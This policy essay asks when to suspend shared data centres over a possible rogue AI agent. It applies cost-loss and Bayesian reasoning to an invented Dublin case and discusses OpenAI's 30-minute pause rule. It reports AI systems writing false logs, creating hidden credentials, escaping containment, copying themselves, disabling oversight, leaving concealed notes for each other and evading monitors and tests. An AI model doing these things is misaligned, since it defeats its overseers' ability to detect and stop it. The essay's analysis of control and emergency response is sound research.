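# When to shut down shared computing over a possible AI emergency

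## What a mass suspension is and how it can go wrong

A mass compute suspension halts many data centres or cloud services at once, by order or by agreement. Governments and researchers discuss it as an emergency measure against an AI system that has escaped its operators' control. It also halts services for customers who have nothing to do with the threat. Whoever orders a suspension will usually have to do so before knowing whether the threat is real.

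In a hypothetical case, an AI developer in California warns several governments at two in the afternoon that an agent, a program that plans and carries out long tasks without a person approving each step, appears to be running without authorisation on rented machines in Ireland, Singapore and Brazil. The developer licensed the underlying model to another firm and has no access to the machines. That firm sees nothing odd in its logs, but the agent may be writing them. The cloud company that rents out the machines has found eleven suspicious accounts and can close them by evening, but it cannot promise that it has found them all. Its Irish buildings also run the appointment system of a Portuguese hospital group, a Danish bank's card payments and part of Ireland's tax service. The developer's engineers think the agent could have copied itself elsewhere by midnight. An official in Dublin has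 until then to recommend whether to shut the buildings down.

Much of this comes from published planning work. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent on leased capacity that feeds its deployer false logs and creates new credentials under that firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of its access. The official's predicament resembles one in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which describes an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Four groups of players, including current and former US officials, acted as the president's senior security advisers. They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and learned only a week later in game time that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out. In every run, the players doubted that the United States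 could shut down threatened systems on a wide scale. They did not know how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society, and asked for better estimates. They still counted isolating suspect data centres among the "no-regret" steps, worth taking whoever the attacker was, although doing so could cut a hospital off from records stored there.

### Why halting one system can halt its neighbours

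A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network links that keep them running. A cloud provider owns or leases such buildings and rents out the computing on demand. The provider usually pools its equipment among many customers, rather than renting each one a particular machine, and moves their work around as demand changes. A clinic's booking software and a stranger's AI agent can therefore run in the same building, sometimes on the same hardware, without either customer knowing.

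AI companies need this computing to train models and to run them. In training, a large cluster of specialised chips processes enormous amounts of data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, or serving, and takes far less computing. As Colgan and colleagues observe, a dangerous system could therefore run at many small, inconspicuous sites that could never have trained it. A search for a rogue training run would cover a limited number of very large sites, but a search for a running copy would extend into ordinary commercial hosting, which hospitals and banks also use.

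If the official in Dublin knew exactly where the agent was running, they could have it removed without affecting other customers. Other customers lose service when the official's information or tools are less precise. A list of eleven accounts may be incomplete, and a building's main power switch cuts power to every tenant. The losses also spread beyond the provider's own customers. A clinic may buy its software from a company that rents computing from the cloud, and may never have heard of the data centre.

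### Four acts that share one name

Politicians and reporters use "kill switch" for measures of very different scale. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that physical interventions can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre, and that broader action may cause more collateral damage. Stopping a model, stopping a facility, suspending many facilities and cutting networks are separate decisions that harm different people.

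Stopping one model means that its developer stops serving it. In June 2026, the US government, citing national security, ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply, but its other models kept running. No data centre shut down, so a bank on the same cloud would have noticed only if it used one of those two models. However, a developer can switch off only the copies it controls, and in the Dublin case it controls none.

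Stopping one facility means cutting its power or its connection to the outside. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, who considers this easy at a local level: "You literally unplug a cable." Cutting the power may be harder than it sounds, since Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost the grid. A shutdown interrupts service for every tenant of the building, but the better-prepared ones keep a second copy of their systems at another site and can move there within minutes or hours.

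Suspending many facilities at once closes that escape route. The spare site may be shut down too, and the sites still running may not have room for everyone who wants to move in. The damage can therefore grow faster than the number of facilities suspended. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that strong AI systems are spread across many computers, with no single plug to pull, which is the reason to consider a mass suspension at all. The subject here is suspension across many shared facilities, in one country or several, and the other three acts matter as alternatives to it. Vermeer calls a global shutdown "an almost impossible thing to do", so the realistic question is about suspending some facilities in some countries while others keep running.

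Cutting off networks leaves the computers running but disconnects them from everyone else. The order has to reach the many private companies that carry internet traffic, and a single missed route may be enough for the agent to stay connected. The cutoff can also disrupt people who rent no computing, such as shopkeepers whose card readers need a connection or the emergency staff trying to coordinate the response.

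### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control is the threat that would justify a mass suspension. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), defines it as a situation in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Colgan and colleagues, who adopt the definition, distinguish it from misuse by a person and from ordinary technical failure, because in both of those cases the authorities can order an owner to act. In Dublin, it therefore matters who commands the agent as well as where it is. If employees of the licensed firm are using it to commit fraud, the police have someone to arrest and someone who can switch it off, but if nobody commands it, the authorities can act only on the machines.

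Other definitions set a higher bar. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) follows the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which reserves "loss of control" for systems outside anyone's control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". That definition helps planners classify disasters, but it is less useful to an official during an emergency, who cannot yet know how hard it would be to regain control. RAND's definition requires only that oversight has failed and that the results could be catastrophic, which an official might be able to judge in time.

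The broader wording can also cover milder events. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the competing definitions and found no consensus. They proposed three degrees: "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They warn that without a workable definition, people may raise false alarms over lesser events. A mass suspension would be far out of proportion to a deviation and too late for strict loss of control, so the argument over suspension is mostly about bounded loss of control and how to recognise it before the damage is done. Somani and colleagues report that no clear threshold exists for when an incident should set off an emergency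 response.

### The two errors

The official does not know whether the threat is real and must either suspend or hold off. That makes four possible outcomes.

| | The threat is real | There is no serious threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspend** | Justified suspension. If it comes in time, it prevents or limits the catastrophe. Unrelated customers and the people who depend on them still lose service. | False alarm. Patients, bank customers, businesses and public offices lose service for nothing. The provider loses revenue, and whoever gave the warning loses credibility. |
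| **Do not suspend** | Missed alarm. The harm falls on anyone the system can reach, including people in countries that had no say, and some of it may be irreversible. | Correct restraint. Services continue. The costs are those of investigating the warning and of some anxious hours. |

The hospital group loses its appointment system in both cells of the top row, whether or not the threat is real. If it is real, the patients gave something up for a reason, but that doesn't help them that evening. Gruetzemacher likewise argues that severe incidents in general cause harm through both the loss of control and the response to it.

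A suspension that comes too late counts as a missed alarm, and it can be the worst outcome of all because it brings the full disruption of a shutdown without preventing the catastrophe. The forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* recounts an exercise in Washington in which AI experts and former officials faced an AI system that had conspicuously gone rogue. They unplugged servers internationally but took a few months to lock everything down, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players judged that they had lost. One game proves little about how a real system would behave, since the designers and players supplied the assumptions, but it does show that suspending is a good choice only while it can still work.

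Real events are also less tidy than the table suggests. A suspension that worked and a false alarm can look the same from the outside, because in both cases services stop and no catastrophe follows. The dispute over Anthropic's two models is a small example of how long people can argue over an alarm. Anthropic called the June order a misunderstanding, based on a minor way around the model's safeguards that exposed only weaknesses other public models could also find. The think tank CEPA judged that the order, which was meant to stop attackers, had hurt cyber defenders who were using the models. Washington lifted the ban after several weeks. The dispute concerned misuse rather than loss of control, and it affected two products but no shared data centre.

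### Why the question became practical, and why borders matter

In the summer of 2026, AI models entered outside companies' systems during tests. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026), the case that drew most attention was the breach of the software platform Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped a closed test environment. Legislators were meanwhile proposing shutdown powers. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the government order a company to stop its own model, while the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would extend to whole data centres. By September, the British government had rejected the calls for such a switch, Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

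No single legislature can settle when to suspend computing that spans several countries. In the invented case, the warning comes from California, the machines are in Ireland, Singapore and Brazil, and some of the first people to lose a service would be patients in Portugal. If Ireland suspends alone, the agent keeps running in Singapore and Brazil, and the Portuguese patients lose their appointments for little benefit. If Ireland waits for the other two governments, midnight may pass before anyone acts. According to Gruetzemacher, a system that has entrenched itself across borders can be contained only if states coordinate or one state violates the sovereignty of others.

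Coordination depends on what everyone believes has happened. Players in the RAND exercises concluded that an attack by China would call for confrontation, while a rogue agent would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues report that the players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. An official who misreads the cause could therefore alienate the government whose help the shutdown needs. There is some common ground, since the 2025 update of China's AI Safety Governance Framework made preventing loss of control one of its principles, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

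A suspension can cut off users in other countries even when the government ordering it doesn't intend to. *The Anthropic episode*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that after the American directive in June, the two models were as unavailable in the United States as in France, Britain or Japan. IAPP doubts that Washington meant to cut Europe off, and thinks export control was simply the only legal tool available. Foreign users still lost access, and they had no vote in the government that issued the directive.

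There are three views on what the official should do. Some people would suspend unless the alarm is disproved, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants the machines left on. Similarly, Axios reports that OpenAI staff must pause the activity of a suspect in-house agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Others would demand proof of an emergency first, because they fear that officials will treat ordinary faults as emergencies. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* makes this complaint about the June order. A third group would begin by looking for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident, as Feldgoise and colleagues advise, and would go further only if that measure fails.

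## How likely a threat must be before suspension pays

All three views imply a judgement about how likely a threat must be to justify a suspension. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a simple rule that weather forecasters have used for decades. Under this rule, the official suspends if doing so would prevent more harm, on average, than it would cause.

### The cost-loss rule

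Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast*, explain the rule through an event planned for Saturday. The organiser can cancel in advance, which costs an amount C whatever the weather turns out to be. Going ahead costs nothing in good weather and a larger amount, L, in bad weather. If the probability of bad weather is p, going ahead costs pL on average. Cancelling is therefore the cheaper choice when C is less than pL, which is the same as:

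p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the action threshold, so the rule is to act when the threat's probability exceeds it. The weather researchers Thompson and Brier showed in 1955 that this rule minimises a forecast user's costs in the long run. The meteorologist Allan Murphy studied the model further in the 1960s, and Katz and Murphy later treated it as a prototype for weather-dependent decisions. The European forecasting centre, ECMWF, likewise advises in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* that users gain most by protecting themselves whenever the probability exceeds their own C/L.

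The threshold can be low. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith calculate it for Aesop's village. If six villagers respond to an alarm, each gives up an hour's work worth $10, for a total of $60. A wolf might kill three sheep worth $200 each. The threshold is therefore $60/$600, or 10%, so the boy should raise the alarm even if he thinks there is probably no wolf. Up to 90% of his alarms could be false without the village losing money overall by responding to them all. A long run of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that the threshold was too low, although it may make people less willing to respond to the next one.

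For a mass suspension, C is all the harm the shutdown causes, including cancelled operations and lost revenue, and L is the harm the AI system would do if nobody suspended anything. Both have to be in the same unit, so somebody has to put a monetary value on deaths and injuries.

The organiser who cancels avoids the whole loss, but a suspension might not. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, a page from the American weather agency, allows for this with a "mitigated loss", the harm that people still suffer after taking precautions. Suppose a suspension prevents only a fraction e of the loss. The official who suspends then faces an average cost of C + p(1 − e)L, and the official who holds off faces pL. Suspending is better when C is less than epL, or:

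p > C/(eL)

If a suspension costs $20 billion and would prevent all of a $10 trillion loss, both invented figures, it is worthwhile only if the threat is more than 0.2% likely. If it would prevent half the loss, that threshold doubles to 0.4%, and if it would prevent a hundredth, the threshold rises to 20%. Below a five-hundredth, the threshold exceeds 100%, so suspending would be a mistake even if the threat were certain. The players in Washington who took months to lock down the world's servers probably acted too late to prevent even that fraction of the loss.

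The size of L matters just as much, and estimates of it vary widely. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found twelve loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to put a dollar figure on, making rough calculations where the literature had none. Their estimates range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, with human extinction at the top. With C at $20 billion, the threshold is 67% for the mildest scenario and about 0.004%, or one in 27,500, for the worst. Two officials who apply the same rule to the same evidence could therefore disagree about whether to suspend because they have different disasters in mind.

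### Why most warnings of a rare threat are false

The rule depends on the probability that the threat is real given that a warning has arrived, which is easy to confuse with the detector's accuracy. A detector that catches 90% of real threats can still be wrong almost every time it gives a warning, if real threats are rare enough.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why. In an invented example, one suspicious situation in 10,000 involves a real threat. The detector gives a warning in 90% of the real cases and in 1% of the harmless ones. If it examines a million situations:

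- 100 are real threats, and the detector catches 90 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector gives a warning in 1% of them, which is 9,999.
- There are 10,089 warnings in all, of which 90 are correct.

The chance that any one warning is correct is 90/10,089, or about 0.9%. The formula gives the same result directly:

p = (0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.009

Only 1% of harmless situations trigger a warning (the false-alarm rate), but about 99% of warnings are false (the false-alarm ratio), because harmless situations far outnumber real threats. A warning is still informative, because a real threat is about ninety times as likely after one as before.

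Whether a 0.9% chance of a real threat justifies a suspension depends on the loss, L. Suppose the suspension would cost $20 billion (C) and work completely. If L is $1 trillion, the threshold is 2% and the official should not suspend, because ignoring the warning costs about $9 billion on average, less than the suspension would. If L is $10 trillion, the threshold drops to 0.2% and the official should suspend, because ignoring the warning costs about $89 billion on average. The two choices break even at a loss of about $2.2 trillion. An official who follows this rule when L is $10 trillion will order about 112 suspensions for every real threat they stop.

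For rare threats, money spent on ruling out innocent explanations does more to make a warning believable than money spent on making the detector more sensitive. If the detector caught every real threat instead of 90%, the probability that a warning was real would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. If its false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1% instead, that probability would rise to 8.3%, enough to justify suspension even for the $1 trillion loss.

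The base rate is the least reliable number in the calculation, because nobody has a record of AI systems escaping control comparable to forecasters' records of past storms. If one situation in 1,000 is a real threat, the same warning means an 8.3% chance that the threat is real. If only one in 100,000 is, the chance is 0.09%, and the official should not suspend computing even to avoid the $10 trillion loss.

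### Suspend now or wait for a second test

The official in Dublin could also use some of the hours before midnight to find out more. Suppose a second test would confirm 90% of real threats and wrongly confirm 5% of false ones, and that its errors are independent of the first detector's. It would sort the 10,089 warnings as follows.

| | Threat is real | No serious threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
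| **Second test confirms the warning** | 81 | 500 | 581 |
| **Second test clears the warning** | 9 | 9,499 | 9,508 |
| **All warnings** | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |

If the test confirms the warning, the chance of a real threat is 81/581, or about 14%. If the test comes back clear, the chance is 9/9,508, or about 0.09%. With L at $10 trillion and a threshold of 0.2%, the official should suspend only if the test confirms the warning.

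Suspending at once costs $20 billion. The average cost of waiting for the test has three parts:

1. The test confirms 581 of the 10,089 warnings, or 5.8%. Suspending in those cases costs 5.8% of $20 billion, or about $1.2 billion.
2. In 9 of the 10,089 cases, or 0.09%, the test wrongly clears a real threat. The average cost is 0.09% of $10 trillion, or about $8.9 billion.
3. In 81 cases, or 0.8%, the threat is real and the official suspends, but later than they could have. If the delay adds an amount D to the loss, the average cost is 0.8% of D.

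Waiting therefore costs about $10 billion plus 0.8% of D. This is less than $20 billion as long as D is below about $1.2 trillion, which is roughly an eighth of the whole loss.

Suppose the chance to prevent the $10 trillion loss declines steadily between two in the afternoon and midnight, at a rate worth $1 trillion an hour. The official could then justify waiting about an hour and a quarter for the result. But if the agent can do nothing irreversible until it copies itself at midnight, a result at eleven would be soon enough, provided the shutdown takes less than an hour. The official therefore needs to know when the harm becomes irreversible as well as how large it might be.

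The second test is also useful when the first warning is too weak to act on. If L is $1 trillion, an official without a second test would ignore the warning, at an average cost of $8.9 billion. Waiting for the test and suspending only if it confirms the warning costs about $2 billion plus 0.8% of D. The test is therefore worth almost $7 billion if the delay does no harm, and it is worth having as long as a late suspension could still prevent more than about 14% of the loss.

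Jewson and colleagues generalised this calculation for the organiser, who can cancel on Thursday or wait for Friday's forecast and risk a higher cancellation fee. The choice depends on the probability that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to make them cancel, and the probability that the weather will turn out bad even though Friday's forecast was not. In tests on temperature forecasts, the method generally led to better decisions than simpler schemes, although the best simpler schemes did better in some settings.

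The organiser has a big advantage over the official because forecasters can estimate from past errors how much Friday's forecast will improve on Thursday's, whereas the 90% and 5% in the Dublin example are guesses. The two tests may also make the same mistakes. If the agent is falsifying the licensed firm's logs, a second check of those logs could miss a real threat for the same reason the first did. A test that draws on separate evidence, such as the cloud company's own network records, would be more useful than its accuracy alone suggests.

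### Irreversibility argues on both sides

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry. In the basic case, someone must decide whether to develop wild land now or wait. Development is permanent, and the benefits of each choice will become clearer with time. An analyst who only compares today's best estimates will favor development too readily, because this comparison leaves out the chance to learn more and change the plan.

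Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later made a similar argument about business investment. A firm is thinking of building a factory, and the price of its product will soon either rise or fall for good. If the firm builds today, it can't recover the money after a fall. If it waits, it gives up some early income but can build only if the price rises. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. In both, option value is the difference between choosing after learning and choosing before:

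Option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

Here A and B are the results of the two actions, and E means the average over all the possibilities. In the $10 trillion example, the best choice without further information is to suspend, which costs $20 billion. With the second test available, the best choice is to wait, which costs $10 billion. The option to wait is worth the difference, about $10 billion, minus any loss the delay adds.

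Fisher stresses that the option has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn something. An official who waits without ordering a test, or waits for a result that could not change the decision, gains nothing and may lose a great deal. The argument for waiting is good only when someone can say what they expect to learn and by when.

Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains why irreversibility can favour either waiting or acting early. An environmental policy usually involves money that society can't get back, such as the price of filters for power stations, which is a reason to wait until the need is clearer. But pollution may do permanent damage, which is a reason to act before the need is clear. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects, so it can be biased in either direction.

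A suspension also does some harm that can be reversed and some that can't. The Danish bank can process payments again once the machines are back on, but a patient who missed urgent treatment may never recover. If the official waits and the agent copies itself to unknown machines, a later order may not reach it. The official has to compare the irreversible harm from suspending needlessly with the irreversible harm from waiting too long. According to *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* (Sims and Finnoff, 2016), environmental economists have often found that the irreversible cost of a policy matters more than the irreversible damage it would prevent. The paper re-examines that result for damage that becomes permanent past an unknown tipping point. The result may not carry over to computing, since a few hours' shutdown is easier to reverse than decades of investment in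 power stations.

Timing also matters, because an official who waits can still suspend before midnight but may not be able to afterward. In the hours before a possible escape, the case for waiting depends on having a test that will finish in time. Once the tests have run out, suspending early may preserve more options, because the official can lift the suspension if the alarm proves false.

### When the loss has no limit or the probability is unknown

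In practice, the official may not know the base rate to within a factor of ten, and that uncertainty raises the probability they should use. Suppose they consider three base rates equally believable: one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The average is 0.037%, almost four times the middle figure, because the highest rate contributes most of it. Bayes' rule then gives a 3.2% chance that a warning is correct, compared with 0.9% using the middle figure alone. A 3.2% chance is enough to justify suspending when the threatened loss is $1 trillion, even though the official's middle estimate is still one in 10,000.

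In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Weitzman studied disasters so rare that past experience is little guide to how often they happen. Even if the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, nobody knows exactly how wide the curve is, and allowing for that uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely than they would be on a curve of known width. Statisticians call this a fat tail. Larger disasters are less likely, but in Weitzman's model the harm to human welfare grows faster than the probability falls. As larger disasters are included, the amount of present consumption worth giving up to secure one extra unit in the future therefore grows without limit. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

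If the loss L has no limit, the threshold C/L falls to zero, and any possibility of catastrophe justifies any finite cost. Weitzman capped the loss to avoid this, but found that the answer then depends heavily on the cap, which nobody knows how to set. In one of his examples, society values its survival at 1,000 times its yearly consumption and faces a 0.5% risk of a catastrophe that ends all life. It should be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to remove that risk. If the multiple is 100, which is roughly what studies of how much people value their own lives suggest, the figure falls to about 33%.

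William Nordhaus, another leading climate economist, agreed in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of probability distribution matters, but argued that the theorem needs special conditions that are absent from many uncertain situations. He stressed again how limited those conditions are in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). Weitzman (2011) replied that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities, and that the important question was whether probabilities fall faster than damages rise.

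Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of possible worst-case disasters, though he considered climate change more worrying and admitted that this might be little more than intuition. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and past collisions, and less about runaway genetically modified crops because natural selection has already tested countless genetic combinations. An AI system loose on shared infrastructure has no such long record. By his reasoning, its extreme cases deserve serious attention, although the lack of a record doesn't make them likely.

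Some theorists would stop assigning probabilities at this point. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can estimate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. The article *‘We simply do not know’* concentrates on cases where people can describe the possible outcomes but can't attach probabilities to them. One rule for such cases is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If a suspension is certain to work, the worst outcome of suspending is a loss of C, and the worst outcome of holding off is a loss of L. Maximin then favours suspending whenever L is larger than C, however far-fetched the threat.

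However, a suspension might fail, and that possibility reverses the answer maximin gives. The worst outcome of suspending is then the full catastrophe plus the harm from the shutdown, which is worse than the catastrophe alone, so an official who strictly applied maximin would leave the machines on. A rule whose answer reverses over a tiny chance of failure is a poor guide in an emergency. The official would do better with even a rough estimate of how much suspending would help.

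In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) argues for a more moderate rule, which is to take precautions against the worst case when it would be catastrophic. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to grasp how much a catastrophic loss matters even at low probability, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and in some cases nobody can calculate the odds. The first and third reasons apply to the official in Dublin. The second applies less well, because a suspension's harms and benefits could both arrive within hours. The official may still hesitate, though, because everyone will see the cancelled appointments but may never learn that the suspension prevented a disaster.

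Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects stronger versions of the principle, which would regulate an activity without evidence that it is likely to do significant harm. He objects that such a rule "leads in no directions at all", because regulating and failing to regulate both create risks. An official forbidden to do anything that could cause serious harm could neither suspend the hospitals' computing nor leave a possible rogue agent running. In an earlier essay, *Paralyzing Principle*, he nevertheless thought it sensible to spend heavily against a small chance of complete disaster, much as people buy insurance.

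### Would tiny probabilities justify constant shutdown?

Critics worry that this reasoning could let officials shut down the world's computing every week, because even a minute probability exceeds the threshold if the possible loss is large enough. The invented example shows that the worry is reasonable. With L at $550 trillion, the threshold is about 0.004%, below the base rate of 0.01%, so suspending would pay in every suspicious situation, before any detector had given a warning. If L were above about $2,000 trillion, suspending would pay even after the detector had found nothing.

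One response is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. Weitzman objected that this treats a small, imprecise number as exactly zero, and that any cutoff is arbitrary. He had no complete answer to the fear that his theorem, taken literally, would "freeze all progress". He recommended judging each danger by how much people know about it, and continuing to use cost-benefit analysis while admitting that extreme cases can affect its results.

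A better reply is that the calculation sets C at $20 billion for every suspension, when the tenth in a month would cost far more than the first because hospitals would run out of staff who can cover for missing systems, and firms would fail or move their work elsewhere. In the $550 trillion example, suspending in all 10,000 situations to stop one real threat would cost $200 trillion even at $20 billion each, which is more than the world produces in a year. A policy of constant shutdown needs its own estimate of C, which would have to include the deaths and poverty the policy caused.

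Suspensions could also cause catastrophes of their own. A long shutdown might cripple food supplies or medical care, or a government might mistake the loss of its networks for an attack. Suppose that a suspension has a small probability q of causing a disaster as large as the one it is meant to prevent. The official should then suspend only if:

(ep − q)L > C

As L grows, C matters less, and the decision depends increasingly on whether ep is larger than q. Even an unlimited loss therefore doesn't justify an unlimited number of shutdowns. If a warning means a 0.9% chance of catastrophe and a suspension would be fully effective, suspending makes sense only if its own chance of causing a comparable disaster is below 0.9%. Without a warning, the chance of a real threat is 0.01%, so the highest acceptable risk from suspending is about ninety times lower.

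## The case for suspending unless the alarm is disproved

At midnight, the official in Dublin may still be unable to say how likely the threat is. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. A government that wants to close a business usually has to show why. People who favor suspending unless the alarm is disproved would reverse that burden. After a serious warning, the machines would be shut down at the deadline unless somebody could show that the warning was false.

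Supporters of suspension point first to the size of the possible losses. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who wants British ministers to be able to shut data centres, has warned that "superintelligent AI operating beyond human control could rival a nuclear strike". He is quoted in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a page by ControlAI, the campaign group that worked with him on the proposal. Supporters also argue that officials can switch computers back on but may never regain control of an AI system that has escaped. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) warn that tracking down such a system could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

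The remaining premise is that a capable system would try to keep the evidence unclear. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, says that in controlled tests advanced models tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to escape shutdown. His remark appears in a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). If a system can stop proof from appearing, an official who waits for it may act too late. So anyone who wants the machines left on should have to show that this is safe.

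### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the clearest working example, a rule for the company's own research. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a word or part of a word. They pass anything worrying to larger automated investigators, which check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If staff cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

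Because the rule requires staff to disprove the alarm "conclusively," they should pause even if they think it is probably false. The half-hour starts when staff are paged, and OpenAI allows itself up to 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces to issue an alert. A suspect run could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone follows the procedure.

The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol can use tools. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released, it covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

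OpenAI announced the rule along with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It spent the time strengthening its research environments, attacking them to find weaknesses, and extending the monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time the company had paused part of its AI development over safety concerns, and that work on customer products continued.

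OpenAI had already reversed the burden of proof once that month. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, although nobody had shown that Astra was that dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) summarises Anthropic's position as being that its guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, which in effect claims that it has met the burden of proof in advance.

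A month later, on 20 September, a research model at OpenAI found a gap in the filters that kept it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Then the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI responded by suspending training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. Detection had worked well, but a policy of stopping by default is of little use without a shutdown mechanism that works. The incident involved a single run on the company's own computers.

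### Why a state cannot simply copy the rule

When OpenAI pauses its own research, it bears most of the losses from the delay. A state that suspends shared computing harms patients and businesses who never agreed to take part in an AI experiment. A company's pause can also be far less expensive. If a pause costs a company $20 million and would prevent a $10 trillion loss, its action threshold is 0.0002%, a thousandth of the threshold for the $20 billion suspension in the Dublin example. The company can reasonably pause over doubts that would not justify cutting off a hospital.

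OpenAI's staff are also well placed to disprove a false alarm. They can read the model's logs, they know what task it was doing, and they can stop one run while leaving the others alone. The Portuguese hospital group, which wants the Irish machines to stay on, can do none of this. It has never heard of the agent and cannot show that it is harmless. Reversing the burden of proof makes most sense when the burden falls on whoever holds the evidence, and here that would be the cloud company and the firm that deployed the agent. The hospital would still lose its appointment system if either of them did a poor job of disproving a false alarm.

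A developer also has commercial reasons to dismiss an alarm, especially if its competitors are still training. A rule that makes pausing the default spares staff from having to win the case for a pause under time pressure. Officials have less money at stake in keeping the machines on, so they have less of a bias for the rule to correct. The rule could also make them too quick to suspend if they expect more blame for a catastrophe than for an outage.

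### How well the premises hold up

In the worst scenarios, missing a real emergency would do more damage than suspending needlessly. The losses are much closer in the mildest scenario Apollo Research estimated costs for, where suspending makes sense only if the threat is more likely than not. A presumption in favour of suspending therefore has to specify which kind of threat triggers it. A warning that an agent is stealing computing time should not trigger it just because some other agent might end civilisation.

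The premise about unclear evidence is stronger than it may look, because a rogue agent could interfere with the tests. In the earlier example, a negative result from the second test justified leaving the machines on with $10 trillion at stake, but only because the agent could not interfere with that test. Suppose a rogue agent could fool the test in half the cases where it would otherwise be caught. The test would then confirm only 45% of real threats, and a negative result would leave the chance of a real threat at about 0.5%. That is above the 0.2% threshold, so the official should suspend even though the test found nothing.

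Even if an agent could fool the test every time, the chance would stay at about 0.9%. Deception can keep the official from ruling out a threat, but missing or confusing logs are not much evidence of one unless rogue agents produce them more often than ordinary faults do. The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Forlini reports that before the July breach of Hugging Face, the company's agents had cooperated for months by leaving notes on a message board that staff did not know about. That sounds like concealment, but better monitoring might have found the notes. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called close attention to agent logs "101 of agent monitoring".

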